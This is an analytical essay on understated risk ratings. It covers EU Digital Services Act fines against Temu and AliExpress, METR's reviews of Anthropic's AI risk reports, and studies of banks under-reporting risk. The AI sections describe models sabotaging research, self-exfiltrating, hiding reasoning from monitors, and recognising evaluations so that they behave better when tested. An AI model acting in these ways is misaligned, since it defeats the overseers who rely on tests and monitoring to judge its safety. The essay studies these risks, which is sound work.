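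The European Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu (known as mystery shopping) rather than rely on the company's figures. It also used data from customs and from the market surveillance authorities that check product safety. In July 2025, it told Temu that consumers were very likely to find non-compliant products on the platform (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The finding was preliminary, so Temu could see the evidence and respond before any decision.

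On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act and listed three faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It had "seriously underestimated" how often EU consumers were likely to come across illegal items. It had also not properly assessed how its recommender systems and the influencers paid to promote products could spread those items further.

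In the tests, a very high percentage of chargers failed basic safety checks. A high percentage of baby toys carried medium or high safety risks because they contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance data showed high rates of non-compliance in the same categories.

Two of the three faults make Temu's conclusion unsupported. A company that studies only the sector as a whole has no basis for estimating the risk on its own site, whether that risk is high or low. Only the finding that Temu underestimated the risk concerns its level, and it is the closest DSA enforcement has yet come to proving that a company rated its own risk too low. The Commission's announcement gives neither the category Temu assigned nor the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far apart they were.

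The test is also limited because the Commission picked product types it had reason to worry about, so a failure rate for chargers doesn't give the rate for everything on the site. If 80% of chargers were unsafe and chargers made up 1% of sales, unsafe chargers would account for 0.8% of purchases. BEUC's work makes it less likely that the problem was confined to the tested categories. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that BEUC tested toys from Temu and found some with up to 240 times the permitted amount of phthalates, which can harm reproduction. BEUC also found risks in jewellery, shoes, cosmetics and items that touch food.

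A risk rating also depends on whether exposure is counted by purchase or by customer. If 5% of the items sold on a marketplace were illegal, a customer who bought 20 would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one illegal item (1 − 0.95^20). A company could call the risk unlikely by counting purchases, and a regulator could call it very likely by counting customers, even if they agreed about every product. The DSA does not say which to use. Temu might have used this ambiguity in its defence if it had measured its own rate, but the Commission's main complaint was that it had not.

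### Temu's objections

Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first DSA assessment, from 2024, and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". It said it had cooperated throughout and had since strengthened its risk assessment, governance and user protection.

Temu is right about the date, since the faults that the Commission listed are in the 2024 assessment, which Temu wrote only a few months after it became subject to the Act's heaviest duties. But the Commission also used Temu's interim 2025 risk assessment as evidence. Inexperience also doesn't explain why Temu assessed the products on its marketplace from information about its sector, when it could have bought some chargers and had them tested, as the Commission did.

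The penalty did not itself produce a new rating, but the Commission gave Temu until 28 August to submit an action plan for fixing its risk assessment. It accepted the plan on 26 October. Under the plan, described in EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026), Temu must base its assessment on evidence about its own marketplace and check whether its safeguards work. It must also examine gaps in moderation, whether its recommendations make illegal listings more visible, and how sellers could misuse its promotional features. Temu has four months from 26 October to put the plan in place, and must produce a separate interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. A Temu spokesperson said that the company had changed its approach to risk assessment since 2024.

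The plan changes the evidence behind Temu's future ratings, but Temu will still decide the ratings itself. If the plan is carried out well, Temu should find it harder to sustain an underestimate, because it will hold test results that the Commission can ask to see. However, the process is slow. The Commission took 19 months from opening proceedings to reach its decision, and the deadline for carrying out the plan is February 2027, almost 28 months after proceedings opened. Temu will have written at least two further assessments by then.

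### A high rating that changed nothing

On 17 November 2026, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission reached a second preliminary finding, this time on whether Temu's safeguards met Article 35. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6% over checks on unsafe products* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Commission's account of Temu's product checks. Temu classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but did not give them priority in its physical inspections. It often failed to follow up on spot-check results and did not inspect more as listings grew. It asked sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products and often didn't read the ones it received.

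Temu's rating for these categories agrees with the Commission's tests, but it had little effect on what the company did. An audit of the rating alone would not have found this problem. Any residual rating that credits Temu's inspections with lowering the risk of unsafe toys would also rely on inspections that did not focus on toys.

The Commission raised similar problems with moderation and penalties. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu moderated listings mainly by looking at the information in them and at its own terms, and paid too little attention to whether the products were safe. The number of human moderators had not kept up with the growth in listings. Temu penalised single stores, so a trader whose store it closed could keep selling from another. Traders could also commit many serious infringements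 before Temu suspended any of their stores.

These claims are all still provisional. Temu can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services will give its view before any decision. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. As Rijo notes, the Commission published no percentages or counts, only phrases such as "very small share". Its other investigations of Temu, into addictive design, recommender transparency and researchers' access to data, were still open in May 2026.

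### AliExpress

The Commission fined AliExpress, the marketplace owned by Alibaba, €550 million on 20 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that the decision faults both the company's safeguards and its risk assessment. AliExpress had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods spreading on its site or checked whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings. Stan mentions no risk tier, so the case shows a faulty assessment but does not establish that AliExpress placed the risk in too low a tier.

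A company's assessment can be wrong even if nobody invents a number. AliExpress judged its moderation by a single measure that made it look effective, while counterfeit clothing, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks, even after someone had flagged them. Any single measure can mislead in this way. If a marketplace finds 100 illegal listings and removes 95, its removal rate is 95%, but if the site had 1,000 illegal listings, it removed fewer than 10% of them. X's claim that 99% of its restricted-reach labels were correct was based on a similarly narrow count.

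In its own tests, the Commission found that AliExpress's recommender and advertising systems promoted illegal products to shoppers before the company removed them. AliExpress did not enforce its penalty policy for bad sellers, and traders avoided stricter checks by listing their goods in the wrong category. To block fakes, the company checked that sellers had a brand's permission, but this system was understaffed and easy to get around. A residual risk rating that gave full credit for these safeguards would have been too low, because they mostly did not work in practice.

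In June 2025 AliExpress made binding procedural commitments to the Commission on risk management, advertising transparency and its affiliate programme, Jahangir reports. It accepted a trustee to monitor it and avoided a fine at the time, but the Commission kept investigating the spread of illegal products and concluded that investigation with its largest DSA fine so far.

### Why the tested platforms are marketplaces

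Both findings against a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act (DSA) concern online shops. A laboratory can test whether a charger meets the safety standard, so the Commission could buy a sample and compare the result with what the company had written. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for shortcomings in advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge, which have no direct bearing on how X rated its risks.

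There is no such test for hateful posts or teenagers' lost sleep. That may explain the lack of a comparable finding against a social network more than any difference in honesty between shops and social networks does.

The Commission has started to use the risk reports of social networks as evidence. Jahangir writes that the Commission has also looked at how Meta builds and justifies its assessment in its proceedings against the company. According to *Digital Services Act*, on the news site EU Reporter, the Commission opened an investigation of Snapchat after analysing the company's risk assessments from 2023, 2024 and 2025. It also drew on Snapchat's answers to questions about its age checks and about how it keeps all users away from illegal products such as drugs, and minors away from age-restricted ones such as vapes. The Dutch consumer authority had gathered information on vape sales to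 minors. Investigators can count these sales much as they counted unsafe chargers.

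## AI developers: risk reports against outside reviews

Nobody can check a rating of catastrophic AI risk by buying samples, as the Commission could with chargers sold on Temu. The closest outside check on an AI developer's ratings is a series of reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. For five ratings between October 2025 and November 2026, METR read unpublished material behind Anthropic's risk reports and wrote whether it agreed with the company's stated level.

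| Anthropic's report | Risk | Anthropic's level | METR on the level | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed | Adequate, with three significant issues |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | Several weak steps |
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Agreed | Questioned the method |
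| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's level in all five cases, but five cases are very few. If METR had a 45% chance of disagreeing with each rating, it would still agree five times in a row about one time in 20. The cases also aren't independent, since one reviewer judged successive models from one company. METR knew Anthropic's level before forming its own view, which may have made agreement more likely. Anthropic has allowed more outside review than any other developer, so readers know more about the weaknesses in its ratings than about those in its competitors' ratings, which may be worse.

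### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the sabotage risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as very low, "but not fully negligible". By sabotage they meant a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes, including planting flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company. They argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

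METR began its review on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted draft, a critical review by another Anthropic team, sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

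In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the risk level but found nine minor issues and three significant ones, none serious enough to overturn it. Anthropic had argued that a model with a hidden motive would reveal it somewhere in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might never put such a motive into words. It also thought that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the model recognising when it was being tested, and had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or corrupt training data.

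The review's most concrete correction concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, so a chain of thought with no mention of cheating is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report but kept the rating. Readers of the public report could not have prompted this correction, because Anthropic had given its first answer in private.

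METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates helped to show that the model was not dramatically more capable. METR also worded its own rating loosely, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. Anthropic would treat these as two different levels in August 2026.

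### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same level. METR saw an unredacted copy, which includes five passages that the public version leaves out, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found more weaknesses in the argument than it had in 2025. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests the company runs before a release to look for harmful behaviour. The model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

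METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. The evidence is also more useful for judging the model's abilities than its intentions. Many people had tried to find out what the model could do, so an extraordinary skill would probably have surfaced. But sabotage meant to stay hidden, or to cause harm only later, would not show up as an incident within weeks.

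Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March, and METR published a review of each version. METR recommends its review of the original because it covers what Anthropic wrote before METR commented. Someone who read only the corrected report and a favourable review of it would underestimate how much METR had found.

### Automated research in February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also covered the danger that AI systems could do research and development (R&D) on their own, which might speed up dangerous science or AI development. The company called the risk of a catastrophe from this very low, arguing that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

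Anthropic's models had nearly reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the rating relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was not quite true. Five had at first chosen an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one without a clear answer.

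In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also criticised the survey's design. The lowest answer available was "Below 50%", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changes were likely to be towards lower risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

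METR was sceptical of such surveys partly because software developers in its own trial overestimated how much AI was helping them. The trial shows that people who use AI every day can be wrong about its effect on their work. But the same error would make employees rate a model too highly, so it doesn't show that this survey understated the risk.

METR also objected that showing a model cannot replace a researcher doesn't show that the risk is very low. AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously.

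METR concluded that it would probably disagree with the rating based only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field. This is the clearest example of an unsupported rating that the reviewer still thought was right. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and dropped that point from the second version of its review. METR kept its objections to the survey's design and to the logic, and the rating did not change.

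### What Anthropic corrected itself

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered its models up to 15 July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, notes that the ratings rose in two of the four risk categories, though neither went above "low". One was misalignment in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution after senior staff had argued on both sides.

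The other increase corrected a mistake. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many with screening too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers the filters are meant to stop. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so the only way to find misuse was to go back to the raw transcripts.

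Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people sent in those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Employees then went through the remaining 62 by hand, together with a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. None of these was a clear case of worrying misuse, but the information in a few conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

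That is fairly reassuring, but if 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain nothing concerning, as many as 35 or so of the 378 could still be concerning, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's requests would have looked like red-teaming. The search also doesn't show how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

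Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", after originally publishing a rating of "very low". It explained that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Both ratings cover the same risk at the same date, so a change in the models can't explain the difference. Anthropic is not an independent assessor, but it had little to gain by exaggerating its own mistake, so the February rating looks too low. The company also thought the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed.

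Outside review had not caught the mistake. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons. Reading those sections might not have been enough, since the platforms did not appear in the argument. But if someone had asked Anthropic to confirm that the filters covered all traffic, staff might have looked and found the gap, as they did when METR asked about the chain of thought.

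In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. Contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters.

Anthropic also reported that its models may give significant help to people seeking to develop novel weapons. That might have met its old threshold, which covered AI that could "significantly help" such people, but it did not meet the narrower one in the August report. A reader who compared only the February and August verdicts would see no threshold crossed.

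Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the section on misalignment for omissions. In 24 minutes, it produced a review that described the section as candid but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Another criticism was that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them along with the section. Publishing this much self-criticism is unusual, but a model from the same family as the ones under review is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

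METR's review of that section followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. This agreement is therefore weaker evidence than METR's reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, for which it could question staff about the evidence.

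### How fast AI was speeding up research

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In February, the company had written that it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less sure that its models could not automate research.

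The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but a reader told "less than two" gets no warning that the company may be at its threshold.

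In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disputed Anthropic's description of their capabilities, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much better access than before. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so their review relied on records and explanations.

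The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

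AI alone may not have doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, raising the pace to about 1.7 on its own. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore have been literally true. METR's estimate is also for October, while the report covered models up to mid-July.

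Other measures at the same company gave very different numbers. In an informal poll in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but others at METR disagreed. Faster coding may not speed up progress much if experiments have to wait for computing power. A company therefore has a lot of discretion over which of these figures to compare with its threshold.

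Readers can't check METR's conclusion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for this risk, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could make the problem worse. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic also dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

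Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than its official wording. She said that, from a reading of the assessment and Anthropic's framework, it looks as if the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under the framework, either observed or expected acceleration meets the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore changed the classification without conceding that the August one had been wrong. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's papers influenced the change, and Anthropic's own staff were seeing the same acceleration.

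### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has often given its models the higher classification as a precaution when in doubt. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical weapons, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cybersecurity with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

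The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at "High", and had therefore broken California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Both sides accepted the "High" rating, and the dispute was over a separate judgement about the model's autonomy, which OpenAI had tested only indirectly.

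In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff had first retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of a "High" risk rating. This was a stronger test than asking the released model dangerous questions, because it tried to measure how dangerous a user could make the model. Outside experts, including METR, criticised the method before the release, and OpenAI adopted about half of their recommendations. The experts did not assign a rating of their own.

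METR has also evaluated OpenAI's models directly. For its evaluation of GPT-5, it used a list of assumptions like the one it sent Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. These evaluations give METR's view of what a model can do, which readers can compare with the company's classification.

Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, the same result as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, and private firms also assessed it, but Google decided that the model remained below the critical level. Two such results in a row are plausible if the alert works as an early warning, but they would also be expected if the company were reluctant to declare the critical level reached.

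METR has tried another design that makes companies easier to compare. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its Frontier Risk Report covered four developers over the same period, February and March 2026. A review of a company's own report starts from that company's list of threats and its definitions, whereas METR could ask several companies the same questions about the same months. This meets most of the conditions for comparing ratings, though the assessment still depended on what each company agreed to show.

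### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can support a low rating only while models fail it. Suppose a test consists of 50 tasks that a junior researcher could do. A model that solves five almost certainly can't replace that researcher. A model that solves 48 may or may not be able to, because the job includes things the test leaves out. Even a much better successor could solve at most two more tasks, so testers call the test saturated.

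Anthropic had reached this point by February 2026, when it fell back on the survey. In a November 2025 comment, quoted on the forum LessWrong by wunan, a critic had already pointed out that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, and that the company had little evidence left to rule out a dramatic acceleration. METR had recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic develop tests able to show what a model can't do on tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. In August 2026 the company's clearest tests still couldn't detect further gains.

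While test scores can still rise, a company can see its models approaching a threshold and prepare. Once the tests are saturated, the rating depends on softer evidence, such as employees' opinions and combined indexes, and METR noted that the tests behind Anthropic's index were also becoming saturated. A company can then truthfully report that no test shows its model crossing the threshold, because the tests can no longer detect it.

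### Models that suspect a test

Behavioural tests have a different weakness, which METR raised in both of its sabotage reviews. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

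A model that considers whether it is being tested might behave the same as one that doesn't. But the figure sharply reduces what good behaviour in the test can prove. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 cases and the model never misbehaves. By the 3/n rule, its rate of misbehaviour in such cases is probably below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves otherwise, and they are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Even those 40 may include cases where the model recognised the test without writing that it had. METR made this objection about Opus 4, which might have learned in training to recognise tests without visible reasoning.

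Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments. The thezvi commentary objects that the problem would be much worse for a dangerously misaligned model, which has the most reason to behave well when tested.

The objection matters because a test is useful only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and that a safe model passes 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of danger to about 0.1%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 0.9%. The developer can't tell from a pass alone which case it is in.

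## What predicts a rating that is too low

A rating can be too low because the evidence did not show the risk, for example when a model detects that it is being tested. It can also be too low because the company gains from a low rating and has the discretion to choose one. Economists have studied this second cause closely in banks, where they can measure both the gain and the discretion.

### When a lower rating pays

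A company gains from under-rating a risk if

g > p × F

Here g is what the lower rating saves the company in a year, p is the chance that someone detects the under-rating that year, and F is what detection costs the company. Halving the PD on the €10 billion loan portfolio described earlier, from 1% to 0.5%, cut the required capital by €182 million. If shareholders expect 5 percentage points a year more on that capital than the bank pays on its debt, g is about €9 million. If p is 10%, F has to exceed €91 million to make the under-rating unprofitable. In the table, one of these invented figures changes at a time.

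| Situation | Yearly gain | Yearly chance of detection | Penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €9.1 million | 10% | €91 million |
| Bank is short of capital, which costs 15 points more than debt | €27.3 million | 10% | €273 million |
| Outsiders cannot easily value the loans, or the supervisor has little time | €9.1 million | 2% | €455 million |

If banks respond to this incentive, they are likely to understate risk more when capital is scarce, when a loan is hard for others to value, and when supervision is weak. They are also likely to understate it more on large loans, where lowering one PD saves more capital.

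A bank whose low rating is detected may face no penalty if it used the more optimistic of two respectable methods, because it has not falsified anything. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) cites a comparison of academic credit models applied to the same sample of medium-quality bonds. The required capital was 2.8% under the most pessimistic model and 2.3% under the most optimistic, which is 18% less.

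Losses also take a long time to show that a bank's credit model is too optimistic. The capital formula is meant to let losses exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years. If a bank understated that risk tenfold, its losses would still exceed its capital only about once a century. A bank with a very optimistic model may also have borrowed so much that it fails before anyone can penalise it.

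Colliard's theory also predicts that stricter capital requirements can increase under-rating. When requirements rise, banks lend less and the interest rate on loans goes up, so the extra lending that an optimistic model permits becomes more profitable. The prediction assumes that banks face few penalties for using optimistic models.

### Banks that rate the same loan

Large American loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each fund a share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used a supervisory database in which syndicate members report their own estimates for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate of the probability of default (PD) was above or below the median estimate.

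Some banks consistently reported low PDs. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, while another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. Each percentage point lower in a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital as a percentage of RWA) was associated with PDs about 0.07 points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the RWA of a typical loan by about a third.

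The relationship varied by loan type. The table shows how much a bank's reported PD fell for each point its Tier 1 ratio was below the level predicted by its size, profits and borrowing.

| Loans | Fall in PD (percentage points) | Comparison group | Fall in PD (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest third | 0.15 | Other loans | 0.02 |
| Borrower has drawn the money | 0.08 | Borrower has not drawn it | 0.02 |
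| Largest third of the bank's own loans | 0.09 | Other loans | 0.05 |
| Borrower is a private company | 0.08 | Borrower is a public company | 0.04 |

The results for drawn and large loans fit a bank's incentive to report low PDs, because a lower PD saves more capital on these loans. The result for private companies fits too, because public companies usually have an agency credit rating and publish more about themselves, which leaves a bank less discretion over their PDs.

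The effect for risky loans looks largest but is weaker evidence. Plosser and Santos explain it by the shape of the capital formula. To cut a loan's risk weight by 10%, a bank has to lower a PD of 1% by about a quarter of a percentage point, but a PD of 5% by about 1.4 points. A bank that cut every PD by the same proportion would also show a larger effect on risky loans when the effect is measured in percentage points. Half the loans had a median PD of 0.7% or less, while the average was 2.5%, so the riskiest third probably had PDs many times higher than the rest. The banks may have under-rated them by no greater a proportion than other loans.

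This also explains an apparent conflict with the German evidence. Behn and colleagues found the worst shortfall among the loans that banks rated safest, where the default rate was about nine times the reported PD but only about half a percentage point higher. Supervisors would look first at safe loans if they ranked errors by ratio, but at risky loans if they ranked them by percentage points.

A bank might have both low capital and low PDs for innocent reasons. A bold bank may prefer to hold less capital and also be more optimistic about its borrowers. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time and found that its PDs still fell relative to the syndicate's when its capital fell. A bank might also join only syndicates whose borrowers it likes. To test this, they looked at the banks that arrange the loans, which have less choice about taking part, in the first quarter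 after each loan began. The effect was larger in this sample, at 0.11 points. Low PDs are also unlikely to be the cause of low capital, because they raise a bank's capital ratio.

The loan prices are further evidence, though thin, because the test covers only eight banks. For banks with less capital, the reported PD and the terms of a loan explained less of the interest rate, which suggests that those banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the PD.

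The study's main weakness is its benchmark. It doesn't compare PDs with defaults, so the banks with low capital might have been right and their peers too cautious. The typical loan had only two reporting banks, so the median was the midpoint between their PDs. Some of the banks were still testing their models, and their PDs did not count towards their capital requirements, which should have weakened their motive to set them too low.

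Capital is also a poor predictor of any single rating. Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital shortfall, together with a few controls, explained only about 1% of the differences between banks' PDs on individual loans, but about 32% when they averaged each bank's loans in a quarter. Ordinary disagreement between banks about a single loan is much larger than the effect of capital, but it cancels out over hundreds of loans. A supervisor can therefore use low capital to choose which banks to inspect, but not to decide which loans are misrated.

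### Trading losses after equity falls

Banks' risk estimates for their trading positions can be tested against daily losses. Begley and colleagues counted how often the losses of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe exceeded the banks' own value-at-risk between 2002 and 2013. Losses should exceed value-at-risk on only one day in a hundred. A bank may take more risk after losing capital, but an honestly reported value-at-risk should then rise too, so losses should exceed it no more often. More frequent excesses therefore suggest that the reported value-at-risk was too low.

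When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its limit about 1.2 more times during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 times. A fall of one standard deviation is large, roughly from 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. A bank that lost a tenth of its equity would exceed its limit about 0.25 more times. Under the study's assumptions, the larger fall corresponds to reporting a value-at-risk about 20% too low.

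The effect was larger when new capital was harder to raise. It was almost twice as large for banks whose shares had fallen by at least 5% in the previous quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, having one standard deviation less equity was associated with more than four extra excesses, compared with about one in other quarters. The effect was also larger at banks with larger trading businesses.

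A bank that expects to be caught can still profit from under-reporting its risk if capital is more expensive now than it will be when the penalty applies. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is €100 million and the rules multiply it by three, for a capital charge of €300 million. Reporting €80 million saves €60 million of capital. If supervisors then raise the multiplier to four, the maximum, the bank must hold an extra €100 million for the same length of time. If capital always costs 5 percentage points more than debt, the bank gains €3 million and risks losing €5 million, so under-reporting is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 60%. If capital costs 15 points more during a crisis and 5 points afterwards, the gain is €9 million, and under-reporting is profitable even if detection is certain.

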